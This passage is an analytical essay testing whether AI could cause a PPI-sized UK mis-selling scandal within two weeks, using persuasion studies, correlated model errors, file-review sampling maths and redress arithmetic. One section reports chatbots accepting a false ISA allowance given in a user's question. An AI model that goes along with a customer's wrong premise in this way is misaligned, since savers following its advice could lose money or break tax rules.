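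The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their results didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Until then its replies had averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54. The team concluded that the AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply.

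In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Donating is closer to buying insurance than changing one's mind about a policy proposal is, though it doesn't commit the donor to a ten-year contract. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the topic, and few borrowers know much about insurance.

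This evidence shows that AI might sell any product very well, but not that it would sell a bad one. A customer in a branch could ask a talkative salesman to slow down, but a customer reading a screenful of plausible facts on a phone may accept them without checking any. The debaters' result suggests that keeping an AI assistant's sales messages short and slow might remove much of its persuasive advantage, though the bank would lose some sales.

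### A wrong answer in every conversation

A bank's AI assistant can mislead customers even without a sales target. Many assistants search a library of documents for a relevant passage and write an answer from it. If the passage is wrong, even an assistant that relays it accurately will give a wrong answer.

Several UK banks sell current accounts that include travel insurance for a monthly fee. Suppose the insurer for one of these accounts lowers the upper age limit for cover from 80 to 70. Someone uploads the new policy for the bank's AI assistant to use but forgets to remove the old one, and the assistant's search keeps finding the old one because its wording is closer to what customers type. Every customer in their seventies who asks whether they have cover is told they do. They keep paying the fee, and some travel without cover. The mistake emerges when one of them is injured abroad and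 the insurer refuses the claim.

Some human staff would have made the same mistake, but others would have read the memo about the new limit or looked it up. The bank would have given both right and wrong answers, and a customer who rang twice might have noticed the contradiction.

A generative system can also go wrong when its documents are right. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a test in which the consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings account, and the annual allowance is £20,000. Which? reported that neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the mistake, and that ChatGPT's advice could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Both systems had access to the right figure on the web but used the one in the question.

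The ISA question was one of 40 that Which? put to six AI tools on money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, according to TechRound. ChatGPT, the most widely used of the six, scored 64%. Which?'s *Can AI replace financial advice?* discussed a test of five chatbots on 15 common personal finance questions. The highest accuracy score Which? reported for money questions was Gemini's 67%.

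These tests are a poor guide to how often a bank's assistant would be wrong. Which? tested general chatbots that anyone can use, some of them in 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. A bank can also confine its assistant to its own products and make it pass difficult questions to staff. The ISA question is more useful as an example of a test that developers can easily miss. They are likely to check whether an assistant gives the right allowance when a customer asks for it, but they may not think to include questions that already contain a wrong answer, as customers' questions often do. For example, a customer might write "my policy covers my bad back, so how do I claim?" when the policy doesn't cover it.

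Who pays for bad advice also depends on whether it came from a public chatbot. About one in six people told Which? that they rely on AI for financial advice, and a Lloyds Bank study cited by Which? found that 53% of UK adults use AI tools to help with savings. Some will lose money by following AI advice, but no regulated firm has sold them anything, so there may be nobody to pay redress. The Financial Ombudsman Service has raised this problem with the FCA, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI*. Bad advice from public chatbots could therefore harm many savers without adding to a redress bill like the one for PPI.

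### A model that disadvantages a group

Credit and insurance models can disadvantage a group without being instructed to, a risk that predates generative AI. For example, a lender might train a model on past customers to predict who will repay. People who moved to the UK recently have short credit histories, and the lender has few of them in its records, so the model's predictions for them are inaccurate and the lender turns down many who would have repaid. This can happen even if the data doesn't include nationality, because the length of a credit history acts as a proxy for it.

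Testing only the average error rate can hide this. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 10% of reliable applicants with long credit histories and 30% of those with short ones. If only one reliable applicant in 20 has a short history, the overall rate of wrong rejections is 11%. A developer who looked only at that figure would think the model was about one percentage point worse than expected, and would miss that reliable applicants with short histories were three times as likely to be rejected as those with long ones.

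Similarly, a car insurer cannot lawfully charge more because of a driver's ethnicity, but a model that prices by postcode may charge some ethnic groups more because of where they live. Whether that is unfair depends partly on whether drivers in those postcodes really make more claims. A model may also have learned from distorted data, for example if insurers found more fraud in certain areas because they investigated those areas more.

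In claims and complaints, what makes a case unusual may not be recorded in any data field. A rule about deadlines would treat a widow who missed one while arranging a funeral the same as anyone else who was late. According to A&O Shearman, the Ombudsman Service warned that rigid or opaque AI tools risk overlooking customers with complex or unusual vulnerabilities.

Zango's argument that firms cannot fully test new systems in advance applies only partly here. Before launch, a lender can compare error rates between groups using simple arithmetic and records it already holds. But about two-thirds of the financial firms surveyed worldwide by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance were not monitoring their AI for bias. UK banks may do better, since their regulators pay attention to bias.

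This kind of harm also would not easily lead to a large redress bill. An insurer that overcharged someone by £100 can refund the £100, but a rejected borrower has paid the lender nothing. The borrower's loss is the extra cost of a more expensive loan elsewhere, if they took one out. Lenders could treat hundreds of thousands of applicants unfairly and still owe each of them a sum that was small or hard to prove.

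### Many firms with the same few models

A fault at one bank can't cause a scandal on the scale of PPI, because that would take many firms. Many lenders sold PPI because it was profitable, but with AI, many firms might make the same mistake at once because they bought their AI from the same supplier.

Ten lenders could use different software packages to read applicants' bank statements and work out what they can afford to repay, but all the packages could run on the same language model. If that model tended to mistake "buy now, pay later" instalments for ordinary shopping, all ten lenders would underestimate the debts of the same applicants. If the lenders used different methods, some would decline the loan, and a borrower might take the refusal as a warning.

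Firms share suppliers. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic, and many used more than one. DIGIT reported that in the UK, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material in the 2026 survey, up from 35% two years before. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships.

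Buying a system also makes it harder to test. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety, according to a Chinese report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). A lender that trusts those assurances may be using a model that neither it nor the supplier has tested on British bank statements.

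Using different models might help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. With a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A bank that chose the most accurate model it could buy would therefore be more likely to share its competitors' mistakes.

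Forecasting studies have also found that AI models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. Their errors had correlations of between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Some of that correlation may have come from answers already in the training data. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates how many independent forecasters a group is equivalent to. For N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). Ten copies of one model, with a correlation of about 0.68, were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

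*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all such results. Two models may fail on the same question because it is hard, even if neither influenced the other and they learned from different sources. Kim and colleagues partly avoided this problem by looking only at cases where both models were wrong, although some wrong answers are plausible enough to mislead any model. A regulator might not care about the cause, since customers suffer the same harm if ten banks make one mistake for ten separate reasons, but the cause affects the remedy. If a shared model is to blame, its supplier can fix or damage every bank's system with a single update.

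Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which works somewhat like a loan market. Language models ranked applicants from their CVs, and each employer interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a language model picked at random from the set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so error does not explain the whole gap. The simulated market was also very small, with 60 CVs and 30 job descriptions.

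UK lenders already draw on the same few credit reference agencies, so when one lender refuses someone, the next often does too. Lenders also add their own data and set their own limits, unlike the simulated employers in the experiments. The experiments make it plausible that several banks would share an error, but they don't show how many would, because that depends on what each bank has built around the model.

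### Harm that has already happened

Automated systems have wronged finance customers before, though the clearest examples are American and involve ordinary software or older algorithms.

Wells Fargo disclosed in 2018 that a calculation error in its mortgage software had led it to deny or not offer easier repayment terms to about 870 struggling borrowers who qualified for them. The software had applied the same wrong rule to case after case for years. Some 545 of the borrowers lost their homes. The bank initially set aside $8 million for compensation.

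Hello Digit ran an app that calculated how much each customer could afford to save and moved the money automatically. The company promised that customers would not overdraw their accounts, but the algorithm sometimes took too much, and their banks charged them overdraft fees. In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the company $2.7 million and ordered it to compensate customers whose refund requests it had turned down.

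The largest of these cases is the closest to mis-selling. In June 2022, three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission over an automated investment adviser. The software kept part of every client's portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. Schwab did not tell clients that its own analysis showed the cash would leave them worse off in most market conditions. People at Schwab, not a machine-learning model, chose the cash allocation, much as lenders had chosen to sell PPI.

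All three cases are tiny compared with PPI's £38 billion, and none involved generative AI. Neither Zango's published material nor DIGIT's account of the October 2026 survey describes a large case of AI mis-selling, the sort of scandal the compliance head predicted. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the regulators presented their survey as evidence about adoption and risk management, not as a count of customers harmed by AI. Problems can also take years to emerge. Citizens Advice published its first evidence on PPI ten years before its super-complaint, and banks have used generative AI with customers for far less time than that. Customers can also be unaware of the harm, as the Wells Fargo borrowers were until the bank told them that software had wronged them.

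### Could AI treat customers more fairly than people did?

There is a good argument that AI could help prevent mis-selling. Before every sale, a program can ask about the exclusions that caught out many PPI buyers, and stop the sale if one applies. It will question the thousandth customer as thoroughly as the first, and it earns no commission. It can also explain an exclusion again to someone who has not understood it. The persuasive ability that Hackenburg and colleagues measured could equally help a bank talk a customer out of a bad decision.

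El and Zou's misrepresentation rates might be lower than those of people. Their experiment didn't include human salespeople, so it doesn't show whether 2% is better or worse than the rate at a busy bank branch. The same goes for the chatbots that Which? tested, since a bank employee might also have failed to query a £25,000 allowance.

However, treating customers alike is an advantage only when the treatment is right. Suppose a million customers buy a policy each year. If staff make independent mistakes in 2% of sales, about 20,000 people a year get the wrong policy. If instead one system handles every sale, and each year it has a 2% chance of containing a rule that is wrong for everyone, the average is still 20,000 a year. But all million customers would get the wrong policy in two years out of 100 on average, and nobody would in the rest.

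| | Staff with independent errors | One system | One system, half as likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number wronged each year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Number wronged in a typical year | About 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that a million are wronged in a year | Practically zero | 2% | 1% |

The AI system in the last column does half as much harm as the staff on average. A bank would be right to prefer it on those grounds, but it brings a chance of disaster that the staff did not.

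Real banks fall somewhere between the columns. PPI sales staff were far from independent. They had similar scripts and commissions, so thousands of them made the same mistakes. Real software faults rarely affect every customer. The old travel policy, for example, misleads customers in their seventies but does no harm to a student. A bank can also limit the damage by offering a new system to one customer in a hundred at first. In the example, a fault would then reach at most 10,000 people in a year instead of a million, if the bank found it before extending the system to the rest.

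## Why firms' checks might miss the harm

Releasing an AI system to 1% of customers protects the rest only if the bank finds any faults before extending the release. Zango's contributors doubted that firms would find them.

### The parts of the governance gap

An AI system falls into the governance gap if the firm fails to identify it, test it, monitor it or answer for it, even if the firm does the other three well.

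| What goes wrong | Example | Why other controls don't help |
|---|---|---|
| The firm doesn't know it has the system | A supplier adds an AI feature to call-centre software that the bank already uses | Nobody tests or monitors a tool that isn't on the list |
| The firm can't test every output beforehand | A customer asks about cover in words that no tester tried | The system is on the list and passed its tests |
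| Reviewers don't recognise a bad outcome | A reviewer approves a policy for a self-employed customer who can never claim on it | The bad sale was in the sample |
| Nobody can stop the system | Compliance staff find the fault on Friday, but the person who can switch the assistant off is away until Monday | The bank knows about the harm while it continues |

A firm can look well governed on each of the four tasks even though many of its AI systems fail at least one. Suppose it manages each task for 90% of its systems. If the same tenth fails every time, the firm has full control of the other 90%, but if a different tenth fails each time, it has full control of only 60%.

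Suppliers make it harder for a firm to know what AI it is using, because a bank can list all its contracts without knowing which suppliers have started using a language model. In 2025 the FCA discussed cyber and technology risks with around 140 firms. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), it concluded that firms find it a "challenge" to assess whether their suppliers' use of AI fits their own risk frameworks.

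The limits of advance testing are, on their own, the least alarming part of the gap, though they worried Zango's contributors most. A bank cannot test everything that a new employee might tell a customer, so it trains the employee, listens to some calls and corrects mistakes. It can manage an AI system that it cannot fully test in much the same way, provided that its reviewers recognise a bad answer.

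Responsibility for stopping an AI system may be spread across too many people. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reported on an older survey in which 84% of firms had someone accountable for their AI framework, but most named three or more accountable people or bodies. Several people can sensibly share responsibility for a policy, but in an emergency each may assume that one of the others will act.

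### How a firm checks its own sales

UK financial firms usually organise their checks into "three lines of defence". At the bank in the earlier example, whose online assistant sells income protection insurance, the first line is the department that runs the assistant. It owns the product and should check its own sales. The second line is the compliance and risk teams, who interpret the rules, advise the department and monitor compliance. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs.

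Auditors in the third line typically work through a plan that covers a firm's activities over a year or more, so they may not look at a new assistant for months. The first or second line therefore has to catch a fault that causes harm within weeks, and staff there rely mainly on three sources of evidence.

In a file review, a reviewer compares a sample of completed sales with a checklist. For each sale, the reviewer checks whether the customer received the policy summary and whether the seller stated the price and asked about existing cover. File reviews can begin on the first day, but someone has to choose the sample and write the checklist.

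**Complaints.** Staff look for clusters of complaints about the same product or problem. But customers can't complain until they notice the harm, and with insurance they may not notice until they claim. Suppose the assistant sells 7,000 unsuitable policies in its first week, and one policyholder in 100 tries to claim in the first year. That would lead to about 70 refused claims over the year, or between one and two a week. Some of those customers wouldn't complain, and a team that handles hundreds of complaints a week could easily miss the pattern in the rest.

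In **outcome testing**, staff check what happened to the customer instead of whether the seller followed the procedure. They might ring people who bought the policy and ask about their work and health, to find out whether they could ever claim on it. This is the best of the three methods at exposing a bad sale that looks fine on paper, but the most expensive, because every case requires a conversation.

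### Harms that look like good sales

Zango's "mismatch" concerns harms that these checks miss. The passage quoted in City AM gives no example, but such harms are plausible.

Reviewers have learned to look for salespeople's mistakes, such as forgetting disclosures, rushing customers or leaving forms unfinished. An AI assistant rarely makes these mistakes, and its transcripts are polite and complete. If it describes the policy as suitable for "anyone who works", a reviewer using a checklist may tick every box and miss that the phrase misled a self-employed buyer.

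Sometimes the file doesn't contain evidence of the harm. If the assistant never asked whether the customer was self-employed, the transcript won't show that the policy was useless to them. A careful reviewer might notice the missing question, but only if the checklist included it or they knew enough about the policy to look for it.

Other harms are visible only when someone compares conversations. An assistant might explain exclusions fully to customers who write fluent English and briefly to those who don't. Each conversation could pass review on its own. To find the difference, the bank would need a data analyst to sort thousands of conversations by how the customer wrote.

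The mismatch is a plausible explanation, but Zango's published summary gives no figure for how often reviewers miss AI errors. A firm can measure this by slipping files it knows are bad into the reviewers' pile. If the reviewers catch three out of 30, their recognition rate is roughly 10%. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of ordinary bags.

PPI gives some idea of how badly people can do at recognising harm. Lenders' complaint handlers had the customer's own description of what happened, yet the ombudsman overturned most of the rejections it saw. But the handlers also had a motive to reject complaints, so poor recognition doesn't fully explain their record.

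### Reading 100 files out of 350,000

Suppose the assistant makes 50,000 sales a day and 2% of them are unsuitable. In its first week it makes 350,000 sales, and 7,000 of the customers get a policy that is wrong for them. Reviewers read 100 files from that week, chosen at random. If *p* is the share of sales that are unsuitable, *r* is the share of bad files that reviewers recognise and *n* is the number they read, then:

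chance of finding nothing = (1 − *p* × *r*)^*n*

If the reviewers recognise every bad file, the chance that they find none is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. If they recognise only one in ten, it is 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 82%. As long as the reviewers read only a small fraction of the files, a sample of 100 is as likely to expose the fault in a bank that makes 5,000 sales a day as in one that makes 50,000.

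Speed does affect how many people the bank wrongs before it finds out. Reviewers who recognise every bad file need to read 50 files on average to find one, which takes half a week at 100 files a week. By then the assistant has made about 3,500 unsuitable sales. Reviewers who recognise only one in ten bad files need to read 500 files on average, which takes five weeks, and by then the assistant has made about 35,000 unsuitable sales.

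More generally, the average number of unsuitable sales before the first discovery is weekly sales divided by *n* × *r*. The error rate cancels out because a rarer fault takes longer to find but harms fewer people each week. A tenfold increase in weekly sales therefore raises the average as much as a tenfold fall in recognition.

But a bank can easily compensate for speed. If sales rise tenfold, it can read ten times as many files, and the number of people wronged before discovery stays the same. Reading more files can make up for poor recognition only up to a point, and it doesn't help at all if reviewers never recognise the harm. Recognition can therefore matter more than speed, and the compliance head's two weeks depend heavily on what reviewers know to look for.

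The table gives the chance of finding nothing with larger samples.

| Bad files that reviewers recognise | 100 files | 500 files | 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13% | Less than 0.01% | Practically zero |
| Half | 37% | 0.7% | Less than 0.01% |
| One in ten | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reviewers with poor recognition have to read 1,000 files to do about as well as good reviewers do with 100. A bank may find it cheaper to choose files from the customers most likely to have been sold an unsuitable policy. Suppose all the unsuitable sales are to self-employed people, who make up a tenth of buyers. One in five of their policies is then unsuitable. If reviewers read 100 files from self-employed customers only, and still recognise only one bad file in ten, the chance that they find nothing falls from 82% to 13%. The bank would need to suspect that group beforehand,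 but it could identify likely groups by listing the policy's exclusions, then sample the customers to whom each one might apply.

All these figures apply only if the bank investigates after finding a single bad file. It may not, since reviewers expect some errors in any batch of sales. If the bank investigates only when it finds at least five bad files in 100, it would do so in only about one week in 20, even if reviewers made no mistakes.

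#### Automated review

A second AI system could read every file. If it flagged half of the unsuitable sales and 1% of the good ones, it would flag 500 bad files and 490 good ones each day. The bank wouldn't have to check all 990 to discover that something is wrong. If staff read 100 of the flagged files and recognised only one in ten of the bad ones, they would have less than a 1% chance of finding nothing.

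This works only if the second system can detect the first one's mistakes. In the earlier travel insurance example, a reviewing system that used the same out-of-date policy would approve every wrong answer. Using a different supplier's model wouldn't correct the policy document, and the two models might share other mistakes. Automated review increases the sample from 100 to 350,000, but the larger sample doesn't help with faults the reviewing system can't detect.

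### What the FCA found in October 2026

The FCA has looked at how firms handle these problems. On 19 October 2026 it published FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement. Its examples come from supervision, from discussions with firms and from the schemes in which the FCA helps them test AI. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article based on a briefing by Latham & Watkins, the guidance concentrates on three areas:

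- the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the treatment of vulnerable customers;
- governance and accountability;
- operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep its services running when something fails.

Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reported that the FCA had found AI governance lagging behind deployment, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. That wording comes from a media alert containing industry comments, so it may be starker than the regulator's own. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlighted the risk that firms depend too heavily on their AI suppliers.

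These findings closely match Zango's account. Unclear accountability makes it harder to stop a system, and gaps in monitoring make it harder to recognise harm. Unlike Zango, the FCA has no compliance software to sell, and it can demand records that an interviewer never sees. Its findings are the best evidence so far that the governance gap is real and extends beyond the firms that spoke to Zango.

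The size of the problem is less clear. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warning that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 financial companies and was ready to act through supervision and enforcement. Failings at 200 firms would be almost universal if the FCA had examined 250, but 200 is a tiny share of the tens of thousands it regulates. The count also doesn't distinguish a bank with an incomplete list of its AI tools from one whose chatbot is misleading pensioners. In addition, lawyers who advise firms on enforcement have an interest in making a crackdown sound close.

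A firm with weak controls has not necessarily harmed its customers, since it might monitor its assistant badly but happen to have one that works. The FCA's findings support the premise that checks could miss a fault, but they do not show how many faults there are.

Firms may also struggle to turn the guidance into a reviewer's checklist. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the findings give little indication of what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). If firms are unsure which outcomes the FCA would consider bad, their reviewers can't reliably recognise them. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone argued in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* that insurers use AI across so many functions that they need different controls for each use. A checklist for an AI sales assistant would be little help with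 a system that settles claims.

The FCA added to its guidance on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers what it expects of technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Including providers makes sense because they may be the only ones who know that a model has changed.

### Could AI make harm easier to find?

The best reply to the third premise is that AI leaves far better records than salespeople did. When a borrower complained about PPI, the dispute often depended on what a salesperson had said years earlier. An AI assistant's conversations are in writing. A bank that suspects a problem with one exclusion can search every sale for it in an afternoon, then write to everyone affected without waiting for them to complain.

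The bank has to keep the conversation, the instructions the assistant was working from, the documents it retrieved and a record of which version of the model it used. Without these, staff may be unable to work out why the assistant gave a wrong answer. If a supplier holds the records, the bank needs a contract that gives it access to them. If the assistant never asked a customer for a relevant fact, the records may not contain it, and the bank would have to get it from the customer.

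#### Automatic alarms

A bank with complete records can also keep running counts across all its sales. Suppose the assistant normally mentions the self-employment exclusion in 95% of its sales, and after an update the share falls to 93%. In a sample of 100 files, chance alone could move the figure by four percentage points, so nobody would notice the drop. Across 50,000 sales a day, chance would rarely move it by more than 0.2 points, so an automatic alarm could catch the change on the first day. High sales volume makes an AI fault more dangerous, but it also makes this kind of change much easier to detect.

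Nash had something like this in mind when he told Salivio that firms need "continuous, real-time guardrails". Unlike an alarm, a guardrail can block a sale, for example when a customer says they are self-employed.

But someone has to decide beforehand to count mentions of that exclusion. An alarm triggered by sudden changes would also miss an assistant that had left the exclusion out from the start, because nothing would change. The bank could add alarms for everything it can think of. But if it had 200 of them, and each went off by chance on one day in 100, staff would have to investigate two false alarms a day on average, and they might soon start checking less carefully.

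#### Staged release

If the bank releases the assistant to only 1% of customers, it makes 500 sales a day, of which ten are unsuitable. Over four weeks it mis-sells to 280 people instead of 28,000, but the smaller release doesn't make the fault any easier to recognise. If reviewers read 100 files a week and recognise one bad file in ten, there is a 45% chance that they find nothing in those four weeks. In that case, the bank would treat the trial as a success and extend the faulty system to all customers.

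A trial therefore needs a better test than an absence of bad news. The bank could ring 500 of the buyers and ask whether they meet the conditions for a claim. If 2% of the policies were unsuitable, good questions would almost certainly identify some of them. The trial group also has to resemble the rest of the bank's customers. Volunteers who enjoy trying new apps may be younger and more confident than the people an assistant is most likely to mislead. If the supplier updates the model after the launch, the bank needs to repeat the trial before the new version reaches all its customers.

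The FCA runs a supervised version of this process, AI Live Testing, where firms try out AI in real markets with help from the regulator and its technical partner, Advai. The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, the first starting in October 2025, and promised an evaluation report after about a year. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* listed financial advice, debt resolution and complaints handling among the uses being tested, where mistakes could seriously harm customers. Barclays, Lloyds and UBS joined the second group, according to City AM. Their participation matters because they serve so many customers, but two groups of that size would cover at most about 20 firms, a tenth of the number at which the FCA has reportedly found failings.

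#### Comparing results between firms

If several firms share a fault, the chance that at least one of them finds it is higher than any single firm's chance. Suppose ten lenders use the same faulty model, and each reads 100 files with a recognition rate of one in ten. Each has an 82% chance of finding nothing, but the chance that all ten find nothing is only about 14%. At least one will probably discover the problem, but the others will benefit only if it tells somebody.

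Firms may be reluctant to tell their competitors about faults, so the regulator has a part to play. The Mills Review, a study for the FCA of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, warned that shared dependence on AI creates risks that supervising firms individually doesn't cover, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The FCA could spot such a risk by comparing reports from many firms. In October it said it would use AI to automate more of its supervision and step in sooner when it sees potential problems, Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported. It will still depend on firms to record and report the right information, because it can't analyse a fault that no firm has noticed or measured.

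#### Off switches

In the example, each day of sales after the bank finds a fault adds 1,000 unsuitable policies. An off switch can stop this at once if the bank has decided in advance who may use it and on what evidence. If a compliance officer has to persuade a committee first, that may take a week, and 7,000 more customers would get the wrong policy.

The bank also needs a fallback. It can stop selling optional insurance without doing much harm, but switching off an AI system that handles claims or requests for help with debt may leave people without money they urgently need. Replacing an assistant that deals with 50,000 customers a day would take 2,500 staff if each could handle 20, and a bank that has closed branches and call centres won't have them to spare. It might do better to restore an earlier version of the system or switch off only the part that is failing, but engineers must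 have built and tested either option before anything goes wrong.

Even a perfect off switch only helps if someone is willing to use it, and PPI lenders were slow to give up a profitable product. If an AI assistant brings in a large share of a department's profits, the bank should give control of the switch to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on those sales.

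## Whether a scandal that size could happen in two weeks

The assistant in the earlier example makes 1,000 unsuitable sales a day. If nobody switched it off for a fortnight, 14,000 customers would have the wrong policy, and if each lost £1,000, the total would be £14 million. PPI redress came to £38.3 billion, about 2,700 times as much. To match that in 14 days, AI would have to cause about £2.7 billion of harm a day. That would happen if, for example, 10 million customers each lost £3,830 over the fortnight.

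A mis-selling scandal has four stages: a fault reaches customers, their losses build up, someone notices, and firms settle the redress. In the sums above, "two weeks" is the length of the second stage.

### Which periods AI shortens

| Period | With PPI | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| The fault reaches customers | Over two decades of selling | Days, or hours after a software update |
| Losses build up | Up to the length of the loan | Little, unless AI moves the money itself |
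| Someone notices | Citizens Advice published evidence in 1995 | Faster or slower, depending on the checks |
| Firms settle redress | Mostly 2011 to 2019 | Faster calculations, but the same legal disputes |

AI shortens the selling period most, since one assistant can do the work of thousands of salespeople. But a customer still pays for a ten-year policy over ten years, however quickly the assistant sold it.

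Detection could take less or more than two weeks. An automatic alarm might catch a sudden change on the first day. Reviewers who read 100 files a week and recognise one bad file in ten would take five weeks on average to find the problem, by which time a two-week scandal would be over.

Redress is the hardest stage to fit into two weeks. In 2012, the busiest year for PPI payments, firms paid £6.28 billion, according to the FCA. At that pace, paying £38.3 billion would take about six years. With good records, software could calculate a million refunds overnight, but it can't settle disputes over whether a firm owes them. The FCA has already written the formula for motor finance redress, but a legal challenge is still delaying the payments.

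### Combinations that come close to £38 billion

A simple formula gives the harm from unsuitable sales in a fortnight:

total loss = firms × sales per firm × share of sales that are unsuitable × loss per unsuitable sale

The assistant in the example makes 700,000 sales in 14 days. The table starts with that one bank, and the assumptions get steadily worse. The £7,847 loss is the estimated cost of the Cornish borrower's PPI over ten years.

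| Firms | Sales per firm | Share unsuitable | Loss per unsuitable sale | Total | Compared with PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 | 2% | £1,000 | £14 million | 0.04% |
| 10 | 700,000 | 2% | £1,000 | £140 million | 0.4% |
| 10 | 700,000 | 20% | £1,000 | £1.4 billion | 4% |
| 10 | 700,000 | 20% | £7,847 | £11 billion | 29% |
| 10 | 700,000 | 70% | £7,847 | £38.5 billion | 100% |

Ten firms could plausibly share a fault if they relied on the same model. The other assumptions in the last row are much harder to accept. If 70% of sales were unsuitable, a reviewer who recognised only one bad file in ten would probably still find one among the first ten files. The ten firms would also have to sell 7 million policies in a fortnight, about as many PPI policies as the whole industry sold in a year at the 2005 rate.

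At that rate, lenders would sell about 270,000 policies in two weeks. Even if every policy was useless and cost the customer £7,847, the total would be £2.1 billion, or 6% of PPI's £38.3 billion. Reaching the PPI total would take about eight months if every sale was unsuitable, or three and a half years if one in five was.

Zango's vaguer claim in City AM, that AI would speed things up, is defensible. A scandal the size of PPI, which took over twenty years, could perhaps happen in three or four if many firms made the same serious mistake and kept making it. For it to happen in two weeks, as the compliance head suggested, sales volumes would have to be higher than the market has ever had.

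A firm can also harm customers without selling them anything new. Suppose a faulty pricing system overcharges 10 million existing customers by £20 a month. The fault can reach all of them overnight, but they would lose only about £92 million in the first two weeks. The overcharging would have to continue for 16 years to cost them as much as PPI.

Mortgages involve much larger sums. UK borrowers owed £1.76 trillion on them in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FCA's *Commentary on Mortgage lending statistics Q2 2026*. If an error added one percentage point to the interest rate on every mortgage, borrowers would lose £17.6 billion a year and take more than two years to lose £38.3 billion. To cause the same loss in two weeks, the error would have to add about 57 percentage points. Banks or borrowers would notice an increase that large by the next payment.

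The warning depends on harm that is both very fast and hard to notice, and those two conditions usually conflict. Customers may overlook an extra £20 a month for years, but 10 million people would not all overlook a missing £3,830. The exception is a loss that customers won't see until years later.

### Quick to sell, slow to cost

The two-week claim is much more plausible if it refers only to the cause of the scandal. Suppose a bank updates its assistant, and the new version recommends the wrong product. Two weeks later another update happens to correct the fault, and nobody ever learns about it. The bad sales stop, but the customers keep their contracts and go on losing money for years.

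Long contracts make this worse. A customer might follow the assistant's advice and move a £100,000 pension to a fund that charges one percentage point a year more. If the pension then grows by 4% a year after charges instead of 5%, the customer will have about £46,200 less after 20 years. About 830,000 such customers would together lose £38.3 billion. This somewhat overstates the loss, since £46,200 in 20 years' time is worth less than £46,200 now, but it suggests that a two-week fault could cause a PPI-scale loss.

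Finding 830,000 customers in a fortnight would be difficult, though, because few people make big financial decisions at any one time. In the mortgage market, for example, lenders refinanced 511,000 loans in the last quarter of 2025 and made 391,000 loans to first-time buyers in the whole year, according to Credit Connect's *Mortgage lending rises to its highest level since 2021*. That is about 93,000 borrowers a fortnight, excluding people moving house. If every one of them took a deal that was one percentage point too expensive on £200,000 for five years, each would lose about £10,000, for a total of £930 million, or 2.4% of PPI.

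Even that loss lies mostly in the future, so the bank has a chance to prevent it. In the pension example, each customer has lost only about £38 in extra charges by the end of the fortnight. A bank that found the fault then could move everyone back and refund about £32 million in total, plus any switching costs.

PPI was also sold quickly, while its cost built up over years. If the Cornish borrower's lender had cancelled her policy after two weeks, correcting the mistake would have cost about £30, compared with nearly £11,000 after ten years. PPI became so expensive because lenders kept selling policies and left customers paying for old ones. AI could compress the selling into weeks, but the bill would reach billions only if firms then failed to find or fix the problem for years.

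### Four past failures

The four best-known comparisons each show how quickly an automated system can do harm and how much that harm can cost, though none involved generative AI and only one was a failure at a retail bank.

| Failure | How long it lasted | Who lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | The firm itself | Over $460 million |
| TSB, 2018 | April to December | A significant share of 5.2 million customers | £32.7 million in redress |
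| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 to November 2019 | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | About A$1.34 billion in refunds and compensation |
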